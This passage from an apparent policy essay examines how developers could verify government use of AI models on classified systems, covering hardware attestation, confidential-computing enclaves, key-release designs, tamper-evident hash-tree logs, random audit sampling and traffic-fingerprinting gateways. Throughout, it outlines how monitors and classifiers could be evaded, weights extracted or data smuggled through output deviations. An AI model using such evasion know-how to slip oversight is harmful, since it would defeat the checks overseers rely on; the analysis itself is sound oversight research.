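The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the cost ratio between an ordinary processor without an enclave and the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

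Newer hardware has performed much better. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on up to eight GPUs with the protections on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 percent of their performance, and poorly configured ones lost 30 to 40 percent. The researchers work at the company Confidential.ai and did not measure how long attestation takes, but they made like-for-like comparisons on a single machine. Performance loss is no longer a strong reason to reject attestation in a data center.

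Compressing a model changes its hash, so a government contractor that shrank the weights to fit a smaller machine would fail the check even if it had done nothing wrong. Better hardware will not solve this problem. Schnabl and colleagues' answer is to have an enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the old hash to the new one. The statement proves that the smaller model came from the original, but not that it behaves the same way. In the prototype, the two models had similar toxicity rates, but their general-knowledge accuracy differed by 7.5 percentage points, so a developer that cares about refusals should test the compressed version directly.

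The design could also let a developer test a model after delivery. The developer could send an encrypted set of forbidden requests into the classified region and receive only a signed score, without showing the agency the questions in advance. The agency would have to agree to run a test it could not read, which its security staff may dislike.

### Linking the hardware to a record of actions

A log of an AI agent's actions is a self-report, and the software that writes it may have been altered. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes attaching hardware evidence to each record. The record contains the action, the person or policy that authorized it, and the outcome. The system hashes the outcome with a fresh nonce, and a security chip signs the hash along with its measurements of the machine's start-up and of the model.

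Sokolov tested four cases. With the right software and a new nonce, the verdict was "attested". Changing the model's measurement changed the verdict to "contested", and replaying an old signature under a new nonce changed it to "expired". The check failed when Sokolov attached a forged outcome to a valid signature. Contested records are the most useful to a developer because they reveal actions that look properly authorized in the log but came from a machine running the wrong software.

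The experiment shows little more than that the steps work together. It used a software imitation of the security chip, an invented record, and a made-up value in place of a real model's hash. Each record also needs a fresh nonce, and on an air-gapped system a courier cannot bring one for every action. Either a verifier inside the region would have to issue the nonces, or the developer would have to accept one signature over a summary of the whole log at each exchange.

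### Objections to relying on attestation

Attestation shows what a machine loaded, but not the purpose it was used for. M, C and L are the same whether an analyst is profiling a foreign officer or an American journalist. The classifier's scores and the logger's entries do provide some evidence of that purpose, and attestation gives the developer a reason to believe them.

Proof that a classifier ran helps only as far as the classifier is accurate. Llama Guard 3, one of the classifiers that Jin and colleagues tested, caught 54 percent of unsafe content, and 41 percent of its warnings were false alarms. An agency that holds a copy of the classifier can also test different wordings of a request until one passes. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof that a classifier ran as proof of safety. For catching honest mistakes, though, a mediocre classifier that is certain to be running is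 better than a good one that somebody may have turned off.

A more serious objection is that a government could run a second copy of the weights on another server, which attestation of the first server would not detect. Cohere's customers don't have this problem because they want their prompts to go to the attested enclave, so they encrypt them in a way that only the enclave can read. In a government deployment, the party sending the prompts is the one being checked, and it can send them to any server it chooses.

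By itself, attestation covers only the machines that the agency chooses to present. The usual response is to deliver the weights encrypted and release the key only to enclaves that pass attestation, so that no usable copy should exist outside them. AMD also offers cloud providers a type of signing key whose certificates do not identify the individual chip. An agency might prefer it for secrecy, but the developer could not then tell ten servers from one server answering ten times. Ordinary attestation also does not establish where a server is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding evidence from a separate security chip to show that an enclave is in a trusted data center, but this too covers only enclaves that take part.

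The expected values are another weak point, because if the approved software has a back door, its measurement will still match. Cohere addresses this by publishing the source code so that anyone can rebuild the software and get the same measurements. On a classified system, though, the developer may not be allowed to see some components, and so cannot work out their expected hashes. The best solution is probably to keep the attested part small. The model, classifier and logger would sit in one enclave whose code both sides can read, and the secret software would stay outside and reach the model only through the classifier. Every security patch to the enclave would still change the launch measurement, so the two sides would need a routine for approving new values. Otherwise, urgent patches would look like violations.

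Finally, this design depends on trusting the chipmaker. Asad and colleagues write that it replaces trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one". Researchers have already defeated attestation on the first generation of AMD processors with this technology. They chained firmware flaws to extract the secret behind the signing keys, without opening the chip, and could then forge reports claiming any firmware version. AMD patched the flaw that gave them access. A government might also press a chipmaker for help, and the leading suppliers, AMD, Intel and Nvidia, are all American companies.

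A developer can lower this risk by refusing chips from the affected generation and requiring recent firmware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same work on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them, although breaking any one enclave would expose the weights. Requiring a processor and a GPU from different companies gives less protection than it seems to, because someone who could forge the processor's report could probably obtain a true report from a real GPU and attach it. These measures would not stop a government that had a chipmaker's full cooperation, but a single office acting in secret would more likely have to find a new flaw in a current chip, which is much harder than switching off a classifier.

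## Confidential computing on a machine the customer owns

Attestation of one server would not stop an agency from running the weights on another. Confidential computing might, because only an approved enclave would get the key that decrypts the weights. Companies already sell this technology, and it works well against a dishonest administrator with ordinary software tools, but a government that owns the server can also take it apart.

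### What an enclave protects

While a model runs on an ordinary server, the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that divides a server into virtual machines) can read its unencrypted weights in memory. An enclave prevents both from reading them.

Intel (2026) explains how its server processors do this. An encryption engine between the processor and the memory chips encrypts everything that leaves the processor and decrypts it when it returns, so the data is readable only inside the processor. The processor derives the main key, which no software can read, from a value that changes when the machine restarts and a random secret that Intel burns into each processor.

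Each enclave gets its own encryption key, and only a small trusted module can use the keys reserved for enclaves, because encryption alone would not separate an enclave from other programs on the same processor. The processor also marks each 64-byte line of memory to show whether it belongs to an enclave. If the operating system tries to read an enclave's line, it gets a fixed filler pattern instead of the data. If it overwrites the line, the enclave gets an error the next time it reads that line. The operating system can still pause the enclave or shut it down.

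The protection has to extend to the GPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how Nvidia's two recent generations of data-center chips do this. At start-up, the enclave and the GPU agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt everything that passes between them. Each message carries a tag that exposes any alteration, and both ends count messages, so an old message sent again fails the check. The GPU also blocks other common ways to reach its data, including through its debugging port and the small second computer that technicians use to manage a server remotely.

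The largest models run on several GPUs at once. In the Hopper generation's eight-GPU mode, traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted, while the newer Blackwell generation encrypts it. A developer that wants to prevent the building's owner from reading this traffic should insist on Blackwell chips. The difference matters little if the developer trusts the owner.

### Keeping the owner out

Confidential computing usually protects a customer's data from the company that owns the machine. A hospital that rents a cloud server, for example, wants to keep the cloud company's administrators from reading its patient records. The hospital has little reason to fear that someone will open the server and attack the chip, because the attacker would probably be a lone employee in a building full of cameras, and the cloud company would want to catch that person too.

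On a customer-controlled deployment, the customer may also own the site where the machine runs. The developer wants to hide its weights from the people who run the machine and stop them from switching off its monitor, but the site's guards work for the customer, the party that the enclave is supposed to keep out.

Companies already use enclaves to hide model weights from a machine's owner. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that many businesses want to run proprietary models on their own premises, near their sensitive data, but developers fear that the businesses' administrators will steal the weights. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies using Nvidia's technology to prevent such theft. SpaceX is also one of the eight suppliers for classified networks, although Nvidia's example concerns business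 customers.

Protecting a monitor from the machine's owner is a different problem from stopping the owner from copying the model. A business that buys a model this way might be tempted to copy it, but it has no monitor to defeat, because Nvidia's design doesn't check the customer's prompts.

### Nvidia's design for proprietary models

Nvidia publishes a reference architecture (a recommended design that other companies can build) for running proprietary models on customers' hardware. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out who controls what. The table shows four roles from that document and who might fill them in a classified deployment.

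| Role | In a classified deployment | Controls | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The developer | The weights, the software that runs them, the conditions for releasing the key | The customer's data stores and platform logs |
| Data owner | The agency | Who may use the model, where answers go, what the logs contain and how long they last | Unencrypted weights and keys |
| Platform operator | The agency's technicians or a cloud company | Servers, network and storage | Unencrypted weights, keys and the enclave's memory |
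| Key-release authority | Open to negotiation | The list of approved measurements and the release of the key | Administration of the servers, by default |

Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how these parties start a model. The developer builds and signs a software package, encrypts the weights and writes a policy stating which package may receive the key. The customer's systems start the package inside an enclave, and the package requests the key. The authority sends a nonce and receives signed evidence about the processor, the GPU and the software. If everything matches the policy, the authority sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The package then decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting prompts.

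Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* prescribes tests of how the design handles failures. An altered package must not get the key, and neither must a server whose GPU protections are switched off. If the authority is unreachable, the model must not start. Technicians may restart or replace a broken system in an emergency. But according to Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling*, if the repair changes a measured component, the authority will withhold the key until someone reviews and approves the new version.

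The rules on logging are the least helpful to a developer that wants to check how a customer uses its model. Nvidia recommends leaving prompts and answers out of the logs by default. The developer decides which events its software reports, but the platform operator decides whether to collect them. A developer could write software that reports every prompt its classifier flags, but the agency's technicians could decline to save the reports. The operator's security log records each key release, including the software version, the time and the reason for any refusal. This would help a developer count the enclaves that received the key, but the design does not require the operator to share the log.

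These rules suit Nvidia's customers. A bank would not buy a model that sent a vendor reports on the bank's employees, and an intelligence agency would object more strongly.

### Tying the weights to a classifier

The same design could make the classifier a condition of using the model. The developer would put the model's software, the classifier and a logging program in one package, built so that every prompt passes through the classifier. The authority would release the key only to that package. If the agency removed the classifier, the authority would refuse the key, and the agency could not decrypt the model's weights. Key release prevents the altered version from starting, whereas attestation alone might reveal the change weeks later.

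Requiring a key from the authority also makes a second copy of the model much harder to use. The agency could copy the encrypted weights to fifty servers, but each server would need the key, and the authority would have a record of each release. If the authority released the key to four enclaves, the developer would know there were four places to account for. This greatly improves completeness, but only for this model. The agency could still send a forbidden request to another supplier's model.

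The developer should include the classifier's settings in what the chip measures, or the agency could raise the threshold until the classifier flags nothing. The package also needs to be free of serious bugs, because a flaw in approved software can leak weights even when every measurement is correct. For this reason, Nvidia's guarantees don't cover vulnerable software inside the enclave.

The agency would also have concerns, because it would be giving secret documents to a program whose memory its own security staff could not inspect. Nvidia lists a malicious package from the model provider among the threats that the design does not address. To reassure the agency, the developer could let it read the source code and build the package itself, keeping only the weights secret. The agency would also control the network, so it could stop the package from sending anything out. Its security officials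 would still have to decide whether they could accredit such a system.

### Who holds the key behind an air gap

The developer would have the most control if it ran the key-release authority from its own offices, but an air-gapped server cannot contact those offices. A courier could carry the attestation evidence out and bring back a key that only the enclave could decrypt. However, the enclave would lose that key whenever it restarted, so after a power cut the agency might wait weeks to use its model again.

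This arrangement would also give the developer an off switch. In one of Nvidia's tests, the model provider disables the key, and the model must then fail to start. Anthropic told a court that it had no remote kill switch, which a developer with this power could not truthfully say.

If the agency ran the authority, restarts would be easy, but an official could add a package without the classifier to the approved list. Nvidia's guarantees do not cover a compromised key-release administrator. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes the company's Trust Outpost product, a version of its checking service that works on a closed network and stores the reference and revocation data needed to check GPUs on site. It would help the agency check whether its GPUs were genuine, but someone would still have to decide which software gets the key.

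A better arrangement might be to put a hardware security module (a small, hardened computer that stores keys) inside the classified region. Before delivery, the developer would load it with the key and a list of approved measurements, and the module would accept changes to the list only if both the developer and the agency signed them. The agency could restart the model in minutes but could not approve an altered package by itself. The developer could not turn the model off from outside unless the parties agreed that the key would expire. If neither side trusted the other to install the module, a cloud company could do it.

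This would protect the decision to release the key. But once the module has released it, the key and the decrypted weights are in the main server's protected memory, so an agency that wanted the weights could attack the server instead.

### The argument from physical control

The main objection to relying on enclaves in a government's own building has three premises:

1. The protection depends on secrets inside the chip.
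2. A skilled person who holds the chip and has unlimited time can get at those secrets.
3. A state that owns the machine has both the skill and the time.

If all three are true, an enclave cannot keep a determined state from the weights or guarantee that the monitor keeps running.

An attacker could extract the hardware's signing secret, forge a report about an approved package, and receive the model's key on a machine with no protections, or could take the weights directly by reading the protected memory. Either attack needs to succeed only once, because the stolen weights can then be run anywhere, without the classifier, for as long as they are useful.

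The chipmakers' own statements support the second premise. Intel says its enclaves protect memory from software that tries to read it, tamper with it or replay old data. Against physical attacks, it promises only partial confidentiality, no protection from replay, and either partial protection from tampering or none, depending on the mode. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the physical attacks in a new academic study are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and adds that it does not plan to issue a fix.

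Nertney and Mandakolathur distinguish "basic physical attacks", which Nvidia's chips should resist, from "sophisticated physical attacks", which are out of scope. The threat model for Nvidia's reference architecture excludes physical attack without making that distinction.

These exclusions concern a real danger, since researchers with physical access have already defeated such protections on recent server processors.

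Chipmakers sometimes fix problems that they have excluded from their threat models. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed another weakness that requires physical access. AMD called it outside the threat model but had already released firmware updates, the first in November 2025. An agency that wanted to exploit the weakness could choose not to install the updates, but a key-release authority could refuse to release keys to any server whose attestation showed the old firmware. This would not help with a flaw that only the agency had found.

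Despite these exclusions, it may still be possible to build a chip that resists its owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that most chip security was designed to protect users from outsiders. Using chips to check compliance makes the user a potential attacker, and engineers have not thoroughly tested existing enclaves and counters against that threat. Outsiders also have difficulty estimating how much work an attack on a GPU would take. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls Nvidia's system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

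The third premise is true of a large state as a whole. The American government can hire specialists, buy identical servers to practice on and keep the effort secret. I expect the objection to hold for current hardware if a government is determined to break the protection and does not mind the cost. The objection is less convincing if the attacker is a single office that must hide its work from other parts of the government.

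### Enclosures that destroy the secrets

One reply to the first premise is to have the device delete its secrets when someone tries to reach them. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection. A tamper-resistant device makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, while a tamper-proof device puts it beyond the means of every relevant attacker. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector see that someone has interfered with it. A tamper-respondent device reacts to the interference, for example by deleting its keys.

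Some commercial hardware security modules already delete their keys when they detect tampering. To protect an AI server in the same way, engineers could surround its enclosure with a fine mesh of sensors that detects an opening, or fill the enclosure with radio waves and watch for changes in their reflections. Another design derives a key from tiny manufacturing irregularities in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes these irregularities, so the device can no longer reconstruct the key. This works even if someone has cut the power, which could disable a sensor that has no battery.

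AI servers are much harder to enclose than the smart cards and microcontrollers that dominate the research. Each accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so the enclosure must let heat out without giving an attacker a way in, and technicians need to be able to replace failed parts. False alarms could be an even bigger problem. If each chip's enclosure had one false alarm every ten years, a data center with 5,000 chips would have more than one a day. A military headquarters would be reluctant to accept a device that might delete its model's key during an operation because a sensor failed.

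Both of the main 2025 studies of hardware verification describe strong tamper protection as unfinished. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that such protection will be essential, possibly against attackers with a state's resources, and call for tests of existing methods on AI chips. They also warn that changes to the chips themselves could take several years to reach production, so they favor measures that could be added to existing hardware. Baker and colleagues say that engineers have yet to design and manufacture suitable tamper-proof server enclosures. They also say that security features built into AI chips face "severe security challenges", and that it will probably remain possible to circumvent all the technical layers of verification until research makes substantial progress.

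Baker and colleagues also consider putting the checks in separate devices attached to the AI chips. Both sides could inspect these devices before installation, and engineers could design them for security instead of speed. This would reduce the need to trust a complicated GPU. But a device that recorded the traffic between chips in a classified data center would contain classified information, and the agency would have physical control of it too.

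### Seals, inspections and the shelf life of a model

The second premise assumes that the attacker can work undisturbed for as long as necessary. Seals and inspections are meant to prevent that. An inspector who finds a broken numbered seal on a server has a reason to ask questions. The seal does not keep anyone out, but the risk of being questioned may be enough to deter a covert violator.

But an inspector needs a security clearance, an escort and the agency's permission to enter a classified site. An agency that wanted to hide something could delay the visit while it replaced the server or copied the seal. The contract could set a maximum delay, treat a refused visit as a breach, and require both sides to keep photographs of each seal. Random inspections would be better than scheduled ones. Even so, an inspection can only show that someone opened the machine, and by then the weights may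 already have been copied.

Attackers also have limited time because chips and models go out of date. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if AI chips last about three years, or customers upgrade every two, each new generation could force attackers to start again, provided that it fixes the old weaknesses. Models go out of date even faster, so an office that needed two years to extract a model's weights might end up with a worse model than it could legally obtain from another supplier. This protects well against a first attempt but less well against later ones, because a method that works on one server will probably work quickly on others of the same type.

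### Custody and accomplices

The third premise depends on the state holding the machine. If a commercial cloud company holds it instead, an agency would need the company's help or a way to access the server without the company noticing. The company would have reason to refuse, because other customers rely on its promise that nobody tampers with their servers, and a scandal could cost it far more than one government contract.

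The cloud company's independence has limits. Secrecy rules may stop its cleared employees from alerting the developer. The company may earn billions from the same department, and a lawful order could compel it to cooperate. Its custody therefore gives good protection against an office acting without authority, but much less against the government acting through formal channels. The developer should also check whether the cloud company's contract lets the agency order a server moved to the agency's own building, since the agency could then end the company's custody when it becomes inconvenient.

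Even when the government holds the hardware, "the state" consists of people who may not all know or agree about what is going on. A covert office would need a specialist to attack the chip, someone to remove the server or let the specialist in, and engineers to run the stolen model. It might also need a manager to explain the missing equipment. Each of them is a potential whistleblower. Suppose that each accomplice independently has a probability p of reporting the scheme. With n accomplices, the probability that at least one reports it is

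1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5 percent, three accomplices give a 14 percent chance of exposure, and twenty give a 64 percent chance. The real chance for a given number of people is probably lower, because an office would choose colleagues it trusts and tell each of them as little as possible. Some might also believe the work was legal and see nothing to report. Still, defeating an enclave would take a team, which makes exposure more likely than when switching off an ordinary classifier, which might take only one administrator.

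### The three settings

Enclaves offer the least assurance on a government-owned, air-gapped server, because the agency controls the building, the hardware and inspectors' access. A jointly controlled key module would still be worthwhile, because it would prevent a technician from accidentally installing the wrong classifier or an administrator from quietly removing the right one. Seals and cleared inspectors would make a physical attack riskier to attempt, but the developer could not honestly tell the public that such an attack was impossible or was certain to be detected.

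A commercial cloud region is the most promising setting. The cloud company could hold the servers, the agency could control its data, and the developer and the agency could jointly control the approved measurements. An office trying to bypass the classifier would then have to defeat the hardware or recruit people from at least one other organization. OpenAI's decision to deploy only in the cloud makes such an arrangement possible, although OpenAI does not say in its public description whether it uses enclaves or who holds the keys.

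The military and the developer both have good reason to protect the weights on devices in the field, but it is hard to check how those devices are used. Neither wants an enemy who captures a drone to be able to read its model, so both might welcome a device that deletes its keys when someone opens it. A small, low-power device could also be easier to enclose than a rack of GPUs. But Nvidia's current confidential-computing design needs a compatible Intel or AMD server processor alongside its data-center GPUs, which rules out most small devices. A drone that has to restart without a connection must also carry its key, so the authority cannot check the software again before each start. And when a device fails to return, the developer may be unable to tell whether an enemy shot it down or its owner took it to a laboratory.

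## Tamper-evident logs: proving that the record of use was not altered

Attestation can show that the agreed logging program started on an agency's server, but it does not protect the file that the program writes. That file may sit on a disk in the agency's building for a year before anyone checks it, and an administrator could use ordinary tools to delete an embarrassing entry. A tamper-evident log does not prevent the deletion, but it can allow people to detect it, even if they are not allowed to read the log.

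### From a chain of hashes to a tree

The simplest design ties each entry to the one before it. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described such a log for computers that an attacker might take over, or whose operator might want to "rewrite history". In simplified form, the machine computes a link for each entry:

link 5 = hash(link 4, entry 5)

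Changing entry 2 changes link 2 and every later link. Anyone who holds the latest link, which is only 32 bytes with SHA-256, can recompute the chain from the file and check whether it still ends in the same value. But an agency that owns the machine could alter entry 2, recompute every link from there on, and present an internally consistent forgery. The chain therefore protects the record only up to the last link that someone else already holds.

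Schneier and Kelsey also use a secret key that changes with every entry. The machine stamps each entry with the current key, replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an attacker who takes over the machine cannot produce valid stamps for earlier entries. If the logging program ran in an enclave, an office that broke the enclave in June could not rewrite its record for May, but it could log whatever it wanted from June onward. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure can protect entries that the machine writes after a takeover. Cryptography also cannot prevent someone from deleting entries, although it can reveal the deletion.

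Their method does not need a network. In an offline variant, couriers carry diskettes containing the messages that start the log. In a cruder one, someone reads about 22 digits over the telephone. An agency could similarly report the latest link from an air-gapped server.

Hash chains are slow to check because confirming one entry means working through every entry between it and a link the checker trusts. Crosby and Wallach (2009) write in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that this might take an 800-megabyte record for a log of 80 million events. Their prototype needed 3 kilobytes because it arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it and a single hash at the top, the root, covers everything.

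The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that help website owners notice when someone has issued a certificate for their site to an impostor. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling give the exact rules. For a log of eight entries, e0 to e7, they produce four layers:

- Entries: h0 = hash(0, e0), and so on up to h7.
- Pairs: h01 = hash(1, h0, h1), and likewise h23, h45 and h67.
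- Fours: h0123 = hash(1, h01, h23) and h4567 = hash(1, h45, h67).
- Root: R = hash(1, h0123, h4567).

The 0 or 1 at the front shows whether a hash covers a log entry or a pair of other hashes, so nobody can present one as the other.

Suppose a checker holds R and wants proof that e5 is in the log. The agency supplies e5 and the hashes h4, h67 and h0123. The checker computes h5 from e5, combines h4 with h5 to get h45, combines h45 with h67 to get h4567, and combines h0123 with h4567. If the result equals R, e5 is in the log, and the checker has not seen any of the other entries. Every doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of about a million (2^20) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

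The developer can also use the tree to prove that the log only grew. Suppose it received the root hash(1, h0123, h45) in March, when the log had six entries. In April, it receives the root for all eight entries, along with h0123, h45 and h67. It can compute the March root from the first two hashes and the April root from all three. Because both calculations use the same h0123 and h45, the first six entries have not changed. If the agency had deleted e2 between March and April, it could not find hashes that produce both roots. For a million entries, this proof needs at most 21 hashes.

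The logging program would sign each root with a key that exists only inside its enclave. The signature shows that the root came from the software that attestation identified, and the agency cannot later deny having issued the root.

### What an entry holds, and what leaves the building

A log entry on a classified server could contain a sequence number, the time, the hashes of the model and the classifier, the classifier's score, a code for the user's account, and commitments to the prompt and the answer. The prompts and answers themselves would stay in a separate encrypted store inside the classified system.

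To make a commitment, the logging program picks a salt, which is a fresh random number of 256 bits, and computes

commitment = hash(salt, prompt)

The agency keeps the salt and the prompt. To open the commitment later, it hands over both, and a checker recomputes the hash. The agency cannot substitute a more innocent prompt, because it would have to find a second input with the same hash.

Without a salt, anyone who had the hash could use it to confirm a guess at the prompt. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a specialized Bitcoin-mining chip, which computes about 200 trillion hashes a second, could recover any text shorter than about seven tokens from its hash by trying likely word sequences for a month. Prompts are usually longer, but office work is repetitive. If an agency's prompts often took the form "Summarize the public posts of"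 followed by a name, the chip could try the names of all 340 million or so US residents in about two millionths of a second. With a salt, the attacker would also have to guess a random number with about 10^77 possible values.

Entries need salts even if they never leave the building. A proof that one entry is in the log includes the hash of its neighbor, and an inspector may have clearance for some of an agency's programs but not others. Without a salt, the inspector could guess what the neighboring entry says and check the guess against its hash. Each entry needs its own salt because opening an entry reveals its salt, and a shared one would expose all the other entries to guessing.

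Only the signed root has to leave the classified system, and it reveals no prompts, scores or accounts. Public logs normally publish the number of entries with each root, but an agency could withhold that number to avoid showing how busy it is.

To check that these 32 random-looking bytes are not an encrypted secret, the agency can recompute the root from its own copy of the log before releasing the root. A malicious logging program could still leak information by testing many salts until the root began with chosen bits. This would leak a few dozen bits at most, and the agency could prevent it by contributing to the salts. The program would commit to a random number, the agency would then add its own, and the salt would combine the two. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a similar "coin-flip" protocol wherever its design needs random numbers that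 neither side can control.

The program should sign roots often, even if couriers rarely carry them out. Until a root is beyond the agency's reach, the agency could restore yesterday's backup, erase today's entries and start again. A hardware security module under joint control could store a root every hour, and a courier could collect a month's worth at once. Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing", so somebody then has to compare the roots with the log to detect any tampering.

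A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show different ones to different checkers. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem unsolved and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. On a classified system, the developer, the agency's inspector general and the staff of an oversight committee might all hold roots. They should compare these roots, which they can do without discussing anything secret.

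### Opening entries at random

To find out whether the recorded uses were permitted, somebody has to read some of the prompts. An inspector with a security clearance could do this inside the classified system:

1. After receiving the month's root, the developer picks a random number and sends it in.
2. The inspector uses that number to calculate which entries to open, so neither the inspector nor the agency can choose convenient ones.
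3. For each of these entries, the agency produces the entry, the prompt, the answer, their salts and the 20 or so hashes that connect the entry to the root.
4. The inspector recomputes the commitments and the root, checks that the root is the one the developer holds, and judges whether the use was permitted.

The agency cannot alter the log to suit the selection because the root has already fixed every entry, but it could still claim to have lost a prompt. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a similar system of random challenges for agreements between rival states, and counts a missing or non-matching record as an outright failure. A contract would need the same rule, or the agency could withhold damaging records by claiming to have lost them.

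The number of entries to open depends on how common violations are. If a fraction p of the entries are violations, n independent choices all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula gives the probability that at least one of n accomplices reports a scheme, if each does so independently with probability p.

If one entry in 1,000 is a violation and the inspector opens 3,000 entries, the probability of missing every violation is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This probability does not depend on the size of the log, so opening 3,000 entries works as well for a log of a billion as for a log of a million. The table extends a calculation by Cankaya to rarer violations.

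| Entries opened | 1 in 100 is a violation | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

At two minutes each, 3,000 openings would take 100 hours, which is manageable for one inspector every few months.

The 95 percent figure holds only if the log contains every use, the entries are selected at random, a violation is visible in a single entry and the inspector recognizes it. If the inspector recognizes only half of the violations, the chance of catching one falls to 78 percent, and the inspector would have to open about 6,000 entries to bring it back to 95 percent. Mass surveillance is the violation least likely to be visible in a single entry, so the inspector would need the right to open other entries from the same account.

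False alarms are another difficulty. If the inspector wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted uses, a sample of 3,000 would produce about 30 false alarms alongside an average of three real violations. An office could then dismiss each real violation as another false alarm. Cankaya recognizes this problem for technical mismatches, which might come from cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray, and says the two sides must agree beforehand on how to investigate them. The problem is worse for use limits, because the two sides may interpret a limit differently.

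Random sampling is also a poor way to find a single grave misuse. If one entry in a million concerns an unlawful strike, opening 3,000 entries at random gives a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. An inspector could instead choose entries by time and place. After the strike on the school in Minab, for example, an inspector with access to a log like this could have opened every entry on targeting from the preceding days. Amodei might then have been able to say whether Claude was involved.

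The inspector can also use the classifier's scores to choose which entries to open. Suppose that one entry in 1,000 is a violation and that half of the violations are among the 1 percent of entries with the highest scores. Violations then make up 5 percent of that group, and an inspector who opens 60 of its entries at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The agency might hide some high-scoring entries when the inspector asks for them, but Crosby and Wallach describe a way to prevent this. Each hash in the tree can also cover a summary of the entries below it, such as their highest score, so the agency can prove that a branch it skipped contains nothing above the threshold. The inspector still needs a random sample from the whole log, because an office that has learned to word its requests carefully will get low scores.

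Sampling also makes some computationally heavy checks practical. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to produce a zero-knowledge proof for a single request to a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving every answer this way would be impractical, but proving a sample of 3,000 would take about 28 days on one GPU, or a day on 28. These proofs would confirm which model produced the sampled answers, but not that the uses were permitted.

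### An intact log can still be incomplete

The main weakness of tamper-evident logs is that an inspector can open only what the program recorded, so requests to an unlogged second copy of the model would never appear in the sample.

Certificate Transparency is meant to prevent omissions by having browsers reject any certificate that is not in a log, so that issuers have to log all of them. A model's answer is just as useful to an analyst if nobody logged it, so a log on a classified system needs another way to prevent omissions.

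One safeguard is to release the weights' decryption key only to the logging program, so that the weights can't be used without it. The program must then write each entry before it returns the answer, or someone could cut the power before the entry is written and keep an answer that has no record. It could also write an entry every minute while idle, so that a missing hour would be noticeable. Before releasing the key again after a restart, the hardware security module should check that the log on the disk still leads up to the last root it stored. Otherwise the agency could restart the program from an old copy of the log. All of this fails if an office extracts the weights from the enclave.

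#### A gateway that fingerprints all traffic

An independent device, rather than the server's software, could record the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Oxford's AI governance researchers published in April 2026, describes a gateway on the links between an AI cluster and the outside world. The gateway hashes groups of packets going in and out and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors can later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the data behind it to a secure facility for checking. If enough of the traffic matches declared work, the cluster had little time for anything else.

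Neither side has to trust the other's chips. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the operator an exact copy of everything the gateway sends to the inspectors. The operator recomputes the hashes and confirms that the gateway sent nothing else. The gateway also removes ways for the operator to hide a message. It overwrites details that a sender can normally choose, such as port numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no information.

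The paper estimates the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. If every token were sent in its own 200-byte message, the hashes would fill 200 petabytes a year and the messages 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for a year's messages would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center, and batching could cut the volume by orders of magnitude. A classified deployment might be far smaller. At the same rate, 64 chips would fill 29 drives a year, at €500 each. A demonstration gateway should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but the complete design has not been tested in hardware.

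The largest remaining gap is in the model's answers. When inspectors rerun a prompt, rounding differences between machines can change the output slightly, so the inspectors have to tolerate small deviations. A dishonest operator could use these deviations to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. For 200,000 chips at full speed, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. For 64 chips, it is about 13 kilobits a second, and smuggling out the same model would take about twenty years. But an office that is breaking a use limit only needs to get answers out, and at 13 kilobits a second it could send about a page of text every two seconds. These figures are worst cases, which assume that the office controls every output of a fully busy cluster. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable could close most of the gap, and the Chinese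 developer DeepSeek has released such software for one of its largest models.

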